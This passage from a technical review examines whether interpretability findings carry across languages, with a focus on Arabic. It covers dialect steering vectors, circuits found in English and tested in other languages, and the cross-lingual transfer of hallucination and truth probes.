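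Elozeiri and colleagues note that their weakest results come from the dialects with the fewest sentence pairs, but the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their vector for Cairo pointed in almost the same direction whether they used 1,000 pairs or 12,000. Although Doha had 12,000 pairs, Qatari answers to MSA prompts scored only 0.069 in ALLaM and 0.002 in Fanar.

Inconsistent differences between Gulf dialects and MSA could also be responsible. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions and the two groups of hidden states are well separated. If each Gulf sentence differs from its MSA version in a different way, the differences partly cancel out when averaged, and the average poorly represents any one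 pair. Comparing the cosine similarities between individual pairs' differences for Riyadh and Cairo would test this.

### Separate neurons and overlapping hidden states

Two varieties can differ consistently in a small part of the hidden state and still overlap in the rest, so the sharp separation between MSA neurons and dialect neurons does not necessarily contradict *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, which found that the hidden states of MSA and the dialects overlap heavily. The neuron search selects only the neurons that differ most between varieties, less than 1% of the total. The overlap test uses the directions in which hidden states vary most, and much of that variation comes from the current word and the topic of the sentence.

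A steering vector can be precise even when single words are hard to classify, because it is computed from averages over many words. Suppose Egyptian and MSA differ by 1 on average along some direction, while individual words vary around each average with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that used one word's position along this direction would be right only about 54% of the time. But the average of 2,000 independent words has a standard error of only 0.11, so the Egyptian and MSA averages are clearly different. When Elozeiri and colleagues plotted such averages for ten cities at layer 16 of ALLaM, Fanar and Jais 2, Rabat was close to Tunis, Beirut to Aleppo, and Riyadh to Jeddah.

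The linear probe in the overlap study was more accurate in the early and late layers than in the middle. Its higher accuracy in the late layers is consistent with where the dialect neurons are. However, the overlap study used models such as BLOOM and mGPT rather than ALLaM and Fanar, so some of the apparent conflict may come from differences between the models.

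## Whether circuits found in English run in other languages

A circuit is a group of attention heads and feed-forward layers that together account for a model's behaviour on a narrow task. Researchers have found most circuits with English prompts. A circuit can transfer to another language in three senses, each of which needs different evidence:

- **Same components.** The heads that solve the task in English also solve it in Arabic. Researchers can test this only within one model, because a head in one model has no counterpart in another.
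- **Same algorithm.** The steps are the same, but other heads carry them out. To show this, researchers have to establish what each head does.
- **Same behaviour.** The model gives the right answer in both languages, possibly by different methods.

If English and Arabic share an attention head, a steering vector made for that head in English has a good chance of working in Arabic. If they share only the algorithm, researchers know what to look for in Arabic but still have to find the components that carry it out.

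### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small, an English model, in 2023. It has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Two other kinds, previous token heads and induction heads, help to detect it.
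2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads reduce the attention that later heads pay to both occurrences of "John". The S stands for subject.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

If a name mover head gave equal scores to "Mary" and to both occurrences of "John", two thirds of its attention to names would go to "John". If the S-inhibition heads lowered both "John" scores by 3, the share for "Mary" would rise to 1 / (1 + 2e⁻³), or 91%.

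Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, looked for this circuit in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, which preferred the right name in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. They counted how often each head made a large contribution across 50 prompts in each language. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between counts for the English task and an unrelated English task was 0.48, so part of the overlap between the languages comes from heads that are active on many kinds of text.

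Path patching is a form of activation patching that works backwards from the answer, one attention head at a time. Most of the heads it identified were the same in both languages and had the same roles.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same architecture, a small version of CPM. The two models share no weights, but their circuits follow nearly the same steps. The main differences are that only GPT-2 has heads that lower the scores of names in general, and only CPM has one that specifically suppresses the repeated name.

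A follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), examined the signals that pass between components in mGPT and Gemma-2-2B on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts grouped first by sentence template, regardless of language, and then by language within each template. A head that several languages share can therefore carry a somewhat different signal in each, so a steering vector made from its English signal may work less well in Spanish.

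### Extra components for English grammar

Zhang and colleagues then chose a task for which English and Chinese need different grammar. The English prompt was of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". Chinese verbs do not change for tense, so the model only has to repeat the verb. The researchers removed parts of Qwen2-0.5B and recorded how the ranking of possible next words changed:

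| Part removed | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three copy heads in layer 21 | past-tense verb falls 142 places | verb falls 202 places |
| Two past-tense heads in layer 19 | past-tense verb hardly moves, present-tense verb rises 83 places | verb rises 5 places |
| Feed-forward parts of the last four layers | model prefers the past to the present form in 47% of prompts, down from 97% | verb ranks first in 24% of prompts, down from 25% |

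In both languages, the model uses the copy heads to select the verb, but in English it also needs components that select the verb's form. Without the late feed-forward layers, it chooses between "walk" and "walked" with about chance accuracy.

The Chinese evidence is weaker, because the model ranked the right verb first in only a quarter of the prompts even before the researchers removed anything. The past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with 了, a marker of completed action, so they may represent something broader than the English ending. Arabic would be a useful third case because it marks tense, as English does, but often by changing the pattern inside the word, as in *yaktubu* ("he writes") and *kataba* ("he wrote").

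### Moving a number signal from English to Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested whether a signal from one language works in another. They studied subject-verb agreement in the first-generation Gemma 2B, using sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager", where the next verb should be "has", or "have" if the subject is "executives".

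In both English and Spanish, head 7 in layer 13 had a large effect on the verb. The head's output varies mainly along one direction, d, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward part reads this direction. Neurons in Gemma multiply two readings of the hidden state x:

a = g(x·w₁) × (x·w₂)

The second factor can be negative, so one neuron can promote plural verbs when its activation a is positive and singular verbs when a is negative. Suppose the first factor is 1.5 and the second equals the position along d. A singular subject at −2 gives an activation of −3, which favours "has". Adding 4d moves the position to +2 and the activation to +3, which favours "have".

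The researchers computed d from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish ones. The model then chose plural verbs for singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting d had the opposite effect. Other words among the top predictions stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence of a shared component than overlap alone, because the English signal had the expected effect in Spanish.

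Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the number of the Spanish verb only when the subject was plural. Spanish also depended more than English on a later feed-forward layer, which contains neurons specific to languages other than English.

English and Spanish have similar agreement rules, and the verbs were all forms of "to be" and "to have". Modern Standard Arabic has different rules:

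| Arabic | Meaning | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| الأولاد كتبوا (*al-awlād katabū*) | the boys wrote | plural |
| كتب الأولاد (*kataba al-awlād*) | the boys wrote | singular, because the verb comes first |
| الكتب وصلت (*al-kutub waṣalat*) | the books arrived | feminine singular, because the subject is a plural of things |

A direction that encoded only "more than one" would produce the wrong verb in two of these three sentences. An Arabic circuit could still use the English number signal, but it would also need components to account for word order and noun type.

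### Agreement in 29 languages

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, covering agreement in 29 languages and six models. Their prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They patched each attention head from a run with one pronoun into a run with another and measured how far this restored the first run's verb form. This gave one number per head for each language, and they correlated these numbers between languages within each model.

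Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the verb forms compared. The overlap extended beyond closely related languages, and the languages included Hindi, Turkish and Hungarian. In BLOOM, the overlap tended to grow during training.

For Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs do not change with the subject, Gidi and colleagues measured how far a patch restored the score of the expected verb. On this measure, the maps of these languages had much less in common with those of the other 24. In all six models, English maps were more similar to those of the 24 when the prompt required the ending -s. They conclude that languages share a circuit most when they require the same grammatical operation.

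Noise is another possible explanation. If the verb is the same for both pronouns, a patch has little to restore, so the map may be mostly noise and would then correlate poorly with any other map. The four languages without agreement also had fairly low similarity to each other, which fits this explanation. Comparing only maps with equally large effects would help separate the two explanations.

The main correlations also ignore the sign of each effect, so a head that promotes the right verb in Spanish and suppresses it in Hindi would count as similar. Gidi and colleagues compared what the heads attend to, and found a similarity of about 0.93 between languages for heads that were important in both. But they divided attention into only three parts, for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, which makes high similarity easy to reach. Even the average profiles of languages with and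 without agreement, which the paper treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

Arabic was not among the 34 languages they started with, and their method would suit it poorly. They kept only verbs whose forms differ in the last token. Arabic marks person in the present tense with a prefix, as in أكتب (*aktubu*, "I write") and يكتب (*yaktubu*, "he writes"). If the tokenizer separates the prefix, the forms differ in the first token, and the filter would discard them.

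An overlap of 0.59 between two languages would also be easier to interpret alongside a baseline, the overlap between two samples of English. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies. On average, the circuits preserved about 90% or more of each model's accuracy. But circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from separate samples of the same band, so much of the variation came from the extraction itself.

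### Recalling a fact

Most of the experiments on grammar leave Arabic out, but a study of factual recall includes it. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compares English with ten other languages in three models. Geva and colleagues had earlier described recall in English as three steps. Given "The capital of France is", the model first adds related information to the hidden state at "France". Information about the relation ("capital of") and the subject ("France") then moves to the last token. Finally, attention heads extract the answer there.

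Fierro and colleagues patched the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. They varied the relation, the subject and the language in three separate experiments. The following invented example combines them. The English prompt is "The capital of France is", and the receiving prompt asks in Arabic for the official language of Egypt:

| What the patched state contains | Expected answer |
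|---|---|
| neither relation nor language | العربية ("Arabic") |
| the relation | القاهرة ("Cairo", in Arabic) |
| the relation and the output language | "Cairo", in English |
| the final answer | "Paris" |

In the decoder-only models XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token received the relation first, then the output language, and then the answer. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

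A last-token state from English could therefore work on a subject that the model had read in another language. Fierro and colleagues infer that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extracting the answer depends on it. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention did most of the extraction in English, but in most other languages the feed-forward layers could extract the answer without attention doing so first.

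The patched state always came from English. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, English took effect earlier than other output languages, so the order of steps may not hold for those languages. Patching Arabic states into English prompts would show whether Arabic follows the same order.

The Arabic evidence rests on 1,790 facts in EuroLLM, 811 in XGLM and 488 in mT5. The researchers kept only facts that a model recalled correctly, so the results do not explain why it fails on others. Many of these failures may occur because a fact appears too rarely in the training text for the model to learn it, and a shared circuit cannot retrieve a fact the model has not learned. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall frequent facts better within each language, with nearly perfect recall for Russian facts that appeared more than 1,000 times.

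### When the circuit fails in Arabic

Only two of these circuit studies include Arabic, and only one concentrates on failures in Arabic. In *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (ICML workshop, 2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on indirect object identification in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained SAEs on layers 5, 13 and 21 to see which features the languages share.

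Performance in Arabic started at 50%, which is no better than guessing if it measures how often the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. The researchers attribute the weakness to sparse feature activation (few features respond to the Arabic prompts) and to fragmented tokens. Harrasse and colleagues also found the problem of fragmented tokens in their later study of models trained from scratch.

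Splitting a name into several tokens could interfere with the first step of the English circuit, which detects a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues used single-token names, so an attention head only had to match one token with an identical earlier one. A tokenizer might split ماري ("Mary") into ما and ري. Because ما is also a common word meaning "what" or "not", matching it would not be enough to identify the name. The prefix in لماري ("to Mary") may also change how the tokenizer splits the name.

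To improve the Arabic results, the researchers took a steering vector from the model's activations on the same task in another language, such as French. Adding the vector raised performance, especially when it was added in early layers. They attribute the gain to a shift of the Arabic hidden states towards the region that languages share. The gain suggests that the model has a usable circuit that Arabic prompts do not fully activate. But the vector carries information about the task as well as the language, so it could help without fixing how the model represents the names. Comparing Arabic names that are single tokens with names that the tokenizer splits would test the role of fragmentation more directly.

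An informal experiment on the same model, posted on an online forum, suggests that Arabic features may also be more fragile. When the experimenter amplified features tied to a famous athlete to twice their normal strength, the Arabic prompt stopped working, but the English one still worked. Amplifying Eiffel Tower features by the same amount did not break the Arabic prompt. At three times the normal strength, Arabic prompts produced words such as the German *gegen* and the Spanish *contra* (both "against"). This is weak evidence about how Arabic features connect to other languages, because the experiment covered only a handful of prompts and strong amplification can disrupt a model in many ways.

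### Moving reasoning features between languages

Models also solve fewer maths problems in some languages than in English. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tested whether features from English solutions could reduce this gap. They also used Spanish as a source. The target languages were Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili, but not Arabic. For English and Korean, the method works as follows:

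1. Find problems that the model solves in English but not in Korean.
2. At layer 20, record the strongest SAE feature at each token of the written solutions. Keep features that appear in this record for English but never for Korean.
3. Rank these features by how many English solutions they appear in. Discard the top half, which often reflects general writing patterns, and the bottom tenth.
4. For each remaining feature, subtract its average activation in correct Korean solutions from its average in correct English ones.
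5. Multiply each feature's direction by this difference, add up the results, and add a multiple of the sum to the hidden state at every token the model generates in Korean.

The table shows accuracy on 311 maths problems for Gemma-2-9B. Without any intervention, its English accuracy was 56.9%. The last two rows show English accuracy when the researchers suppressed the features chosen for each target language, or random ones:

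| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Selected features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| English, selected features suppressed | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| English, random features suppressed | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

The suppression results suggest that the selected features help solve problems in English. The evidence for transfer to other languages is less consistent. The gain in Thai was three more correct answers, and random features helped Vietnamese slightly more than the selected ones did. The researchers also chose the features using correct and incorrect answers from the benchmark itself, so a test on separate problems would be more convincing.

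Song and colleagues report that steering closes 25–33% of the gap between languages, which matches Gemma's averages on two maths benchmarks. On psychology questions, steering with English features closed only 2–14% of Gemma's gap.

Of the 28 features selected for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages, including features for quantity and equality. One feature reached a maximum activation of 63.6 in English but 28.0 in Korean. Song and colleagues infer that the model can perform the necessary computation in Korean but activates it too weakly. This resembles the explanation for Arabic in the workshop study. However, an SAE trained mostly on English text could produce the same difference in activation.

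## Whether hallucination and refusal signals carry across languages

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. A detector trained on a model's hidden states can catch some of these falsehoods without consulting an outside source, but most of these detectors are trained on English data. A detector trained on English is useful in Arabic only if the Arabic hidden states contain the same signal in the same direction. As with circuits, the signal may exist in both languages but in different forms.

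### A probe with the right direction and the wrong threshold

Suppose a probe gives each answer the score w·h + b and flags it as a hallucination if the score is above zero. Here are four invented cases, each with two truthful and two hallucinated answers:

| | Scores of truthful answers | Scores of hallucinated answers | Judged correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
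| Arabic, shifted | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
| Arabic, shift removed | −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Arabic, signal in another direction | −2, 2 | −1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. It depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the choice of threshold does not affect it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 50%.

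In the second row, the average Arabic hidden state lies further along w than the English one, which raises every score by 3. The probe therefore flags all four answers, although it still ranks them perfectly. Subtracting the Arabic average from each Arabic hidden state and adding the English one corrects this. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this method mean shifting in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. Mean shifting can't help in the last row, because it changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

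Mean shifting needs no labelled Arabic answers, but it assumes that hallucinations are about equally common in both samples. If they are more common in the Arabic sample, part of the difference between the averages comes from hallucination rather than language.

### CrossHallu's test in English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models: ALLaM-7B, SILMA-9B, Phi-4-mini, Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Aya-23-8B. Only ALLaM and SILMA were built mainly for Arabic. The English questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions. The researchers translated its 817 questions into Arabic and kept 772 of them. They also used HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions on topics including Arab culture, religion and mathematical reasoning.

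Each model answered the questions in the language in which they were asked, and GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers to label the hallucinations. The detector, a small neural network, had three groups of inputs:

- **Hidden states.** The researchers took the hidden state at every second layer and compared it with the next one in the series. They used cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to match another. They averaged both over the tokens of the answer.
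- **Attention.** They made the same two comparisons between the attention weights of different layers.
- **Output probabilities.** They summarised the highest and lowest token probabilities at each step, for example by counting how often even the most likely token had a probability below 10%.

For a 32-layer model such as ALLaM, the first group contains 30 numbers. Successful transfer would show that hallucination changes the processing from layer to layer in similar ways in English and Arabic. It would not show that the two languages share a direction for truth, because the detector never receives the hidden state itself.

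For tests across languages, the researchers also rescaled each input separately in each language so that its values followed the same bell curve. This removes most of the simple shift in the example above, so if a detector still fails, there is probably another reason.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six training runs, for detectors that use all three groups of inputs on TruthfulQA:

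| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 69.9 | 64.7 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| SILMA | 70.0 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| Ministral | 71.5 | 79.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| Aya | 82.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 57.3 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English works as well on Arabic answers as one trained in Arabic. For Qwen2.5 and Aya, detectors trained in English lose only 3 or 4 points on Arabic answers, but those trained in Arabic lose 10 and 26 points on English answers. On average, using a detector trained in the other language lowers AUROC from 74.5 to 62.6 on Arabic answers and from 71.9 to 58.4 on English ones.

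Changing the questions within Arabic hurt the detectors less. Those trained on Arabic TruthfulQA averaged 69.9 on HalluScore, slightly above the 68.1 of detectors trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors trained on HalluScore averaged 67.6 on Arabic TruthfulQA. When both the language and the questions changed, detectors trained on English TruthfulQA averaged 65.0 on HalluScore, and those trained on HalluScore averaged 58.8 on English TruthfulQA. These averages are no lower than those for a change of language alone, although Alansari and colleagues call the combined setting the hardest.

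### Why F1 can look good when detection fails

Alansari and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. If 80% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 89%. ALLaM's English detector has an F1 of 81.0% on Arabic answers, but its AUROC is 50.7%, so it ranks them no better than chance. The researchers therefore use AUROC as their main measure.

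Qwen2.5's Arabic hallucination detector has an F1 of only 13.9% on English answers because its threshold is so high that it misses most hallucinations. Its AUROC is 59.7%, so its ranking is weak but better than chance. A few labelled English answers would be enough to choose a better threshold, though not to improve the ranking.

AUROC may also be unreliable on HalluScore because so few of the test answers seem to be truthful. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 97.77% in all six runs, exactly what it would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 were hallucinations. If so, its AUROC of 57.0% depends on how it ranked only nine truthful answers. The reported variation between training runs does not include the uncertainty from such a small sample.

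### ALLaM and SILMA

Alansari and colleagues conclude that multilingual models transfer better than Arabic-centred ones, and suggest that heavier training on Arabic weakens the alignment with English. The evidence for this is thin, because the study includes only two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM and SILMA. From English to Arabic, the multilingual Ministral loses more than ALLaM (16.0 points compared with 14.0), and from Arabic to English, the multilingual Aya loses about as much as SILMA. SILMA is also based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, a general model, so its original training was not centred on Arabic.

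ALLaM's problem does not seem specific to language. A detector trained on HalluScore scored an AUROC of 44.4% on Arabic TruthfulQA, lower than a detector trained on English. ALLaM's hallucination signal is weak to begin with and depends heavily on the questions.

SILMA's detector works well within Arabic but ranks answers worse than chance across languages. Results for separate groups of inputs show where this comes from:

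| Inputs to SILMA's detector | English to Arabic, AUROC | Arabic to English, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 32.4 | 42.6 |
| Attention | 70.7 | 63.8 |
| Output probabilities | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Attention and output probabilities | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| All three | 43.3 | 43.9 |

An AUROC of 32.4% means that the hidden-state detector tends to give truthful Arabic answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. Reversing the scores would give 67.6%, so the signal is present in Arabic, but its relation to hallucination is partly reversed. Without the hidden-state inputs, SILMA's English-trained detector comes within 4 points of one trained in Arabic. This suggests that the poor transfer is due more to the choice of inputs than to SILMA lacking a signal that works in both languages.

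Across all six models and both directions, detectors without hidden-state inputs did 3.2 points better than the full detector. This does not fit the researchers' conclusion that hidden states transfer best, although they were the strongest single group of inputs within a language. Someone with only English labels could not have known in advance to leave hidden states out.

### Truth signals that the output does not use

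Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, also included Arabic, but asked models to judge claims rather than answer questions. They gave eight models 1,500 claims, half of them false, in eight languages and compared the logits of the words TRUE and FALSE. They also trained a separate linear probe for each language to test whether any direction in the hidden states separates true claims from false ones.

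For Arabic claims in Llama-3.2-3B, the model's own verdict had an AUROC of 52.3%, close to guessing, while the Arabic probe reached 87.1%. The output step resembles a probe fitted to English, because it reads a fixed direction. To bring the Arabic states into line with it, the researchers applied

h′ = (h − μ_Arabic)R + μ_English

where each μ is a language's average hidden state and R is a rotation. They fitted R to 750 translated pairs of claims so that each Arabic state landed as close as possible to its English counterpart. The fit itself uses no truth labels, though the researchers used labels to choose up to three layers for the correction. AUROC for Arabic in Llama rose to 84.1%, close to the English level of 85.7%.

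A rotation and a shift cannot add information about whether a claim is true, so the model must already have represented that information in a form that its later layers did not use. Across models and languages, the shift alone gave 43% of the improvement and the rotation alone gave 74%. When the researchers scrambled the pairs of claims before fitting R, performance fell well below that of the uncorrected models.

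The correction raised the average outside English in all eight models, but it helped some languages little. In DeepSeek-67B, Arabic rose only from 64.2% to 65.8%, while every other language had at least 82%. On average, English was 4.6 points ahead of the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 2.6 points of this gap to weaker information in the hidden states and 2.1 to the output step (the sum differs because of rounding).

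Part of the second loss may come from the prompt. The instructions were in the language of the claim, but the model had to answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE, so a model about to write in Arabic could lose accuracy for that reason alone. The claims are also narrow. All of them come from 18 templates, and nearly three quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts.

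An earlier version of the study attributed the failure outside English to the truth direction being almost perpendicular to the direction that the output step reads. Ahmad and colleagues withdrew this explanation because the angle was close to 90° in English too. Such angles are normal in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

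### Probes for false premises and translated answers

Xiao and colleagues studied whether models recognise questions they should not answer as asked, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 in eight languages, not including Arabic. Probes transferred best in the middle and upper-middle layers. But even at the best layer, an English probe's accuracy fell from 89% to 79% on Khmer. Probes from languages with little training data transferred better to English than English probes transferred to those languages. The *CrossHallu* averages do not follow this pattern, but Arabic has far more training data than Khmer.

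The models did not fully use what the probes detected. A hint that the premise might be false raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on false-premise questions in Vietnamese from 19.7% to 44.2%. But every question in this test had a false premise, so the hint could have raised the score just by making the model doubt all questions.

*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) translated English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic. It reports an AUROC of up to 98.55% in English, much higher than anything in *CrossHallu*, but on a different task, in which the model read answers that others had written. In one of the two datasets, the correct answers came from the benchmark and the false ones from another language model, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise the style of the false answers.

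| Study | Arabic included | What the model does | Labels outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | yes | writes an answer | new judgement of every answer |
| Ahmad and colleagues | yes | judges a claim | same label for every translation |
| Xiao and colleagues, false premises | no | reads a question | carried over from English |
| Alvi and colleagues | no | reads an answer | carried over from English |

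Keeping the label fixed makes it easier to compare languages, because the same statement is true or false in every language. But a detector for a chatbot has to work on answers the model generates, and only *CrossHallu* tests this in Arabic.

### Three reasons why an English detector may fail in Arabic

The signal may be absent from the Arabic hidden states. Researchers can check this by training a detector on Arabic answers. If the detector works, the signal is present, but it can fail for other reasons. On HalluScore, Phi-4-mini's detector reached only 57.0% when trained on HalluScore itself, but 71.8% when trained on Arabic TruthfulQA. The first detector probably had too few truthful answers to learn from.

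A signal may also be weak because the model had little relevant training in a language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that the internal signal for refusing harmful requests carries over widely when it is found in English, but is weak when it is derived from languages with little safety training.

The signal may instead be present but shifted or rotated. In that case, a detector trained in Arabic works, and an English detector improves once the hidden states of the two languages are aligned. Llama's Arabic verdicts fit this case. SILMA's hidden-state signal is reversed, which is a more extreme case that subtracting an average could not correct.

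The labels may also be less accurate in the second language. *CrossHallu* uses GPT-4o to label answers in both languages. One bilingual annotator checked a balanced sample of 180 labels, 120 of them for Arabic answers, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1%. Even if all 16 disagreements were on Arabic answers, agreement for Arabic would still be about 87%.

Random label errors pull AUROC towards 50%. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong in both classes, the classes are equally large, and the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

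measured AUROC − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 50%)

If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a true AUROC of 80% would appear as 74%. Random errors could therefore explain a moderate drop, but not SILMA's 43.3%, because they cannot push a better-than-chance detector below 50%. Systematic errors could, for example if the judge often mistook hesitant but correct Arabic answers for hallucinations.

Translation is another possible source of bad labels, though good translation can keep this problem small. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared 12 models on professional translations of TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found a smaller gap in truthfulness between languages than expected. It also found that high-quality machine translation was suitable for building such tests, and that language models' judgements matched human judgements more closely than multiple-choice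 scores did. The paper did not test Arabic. Separate agreement figures for English and Arabic answers would show how far GPT-4o's labels can be trusted.
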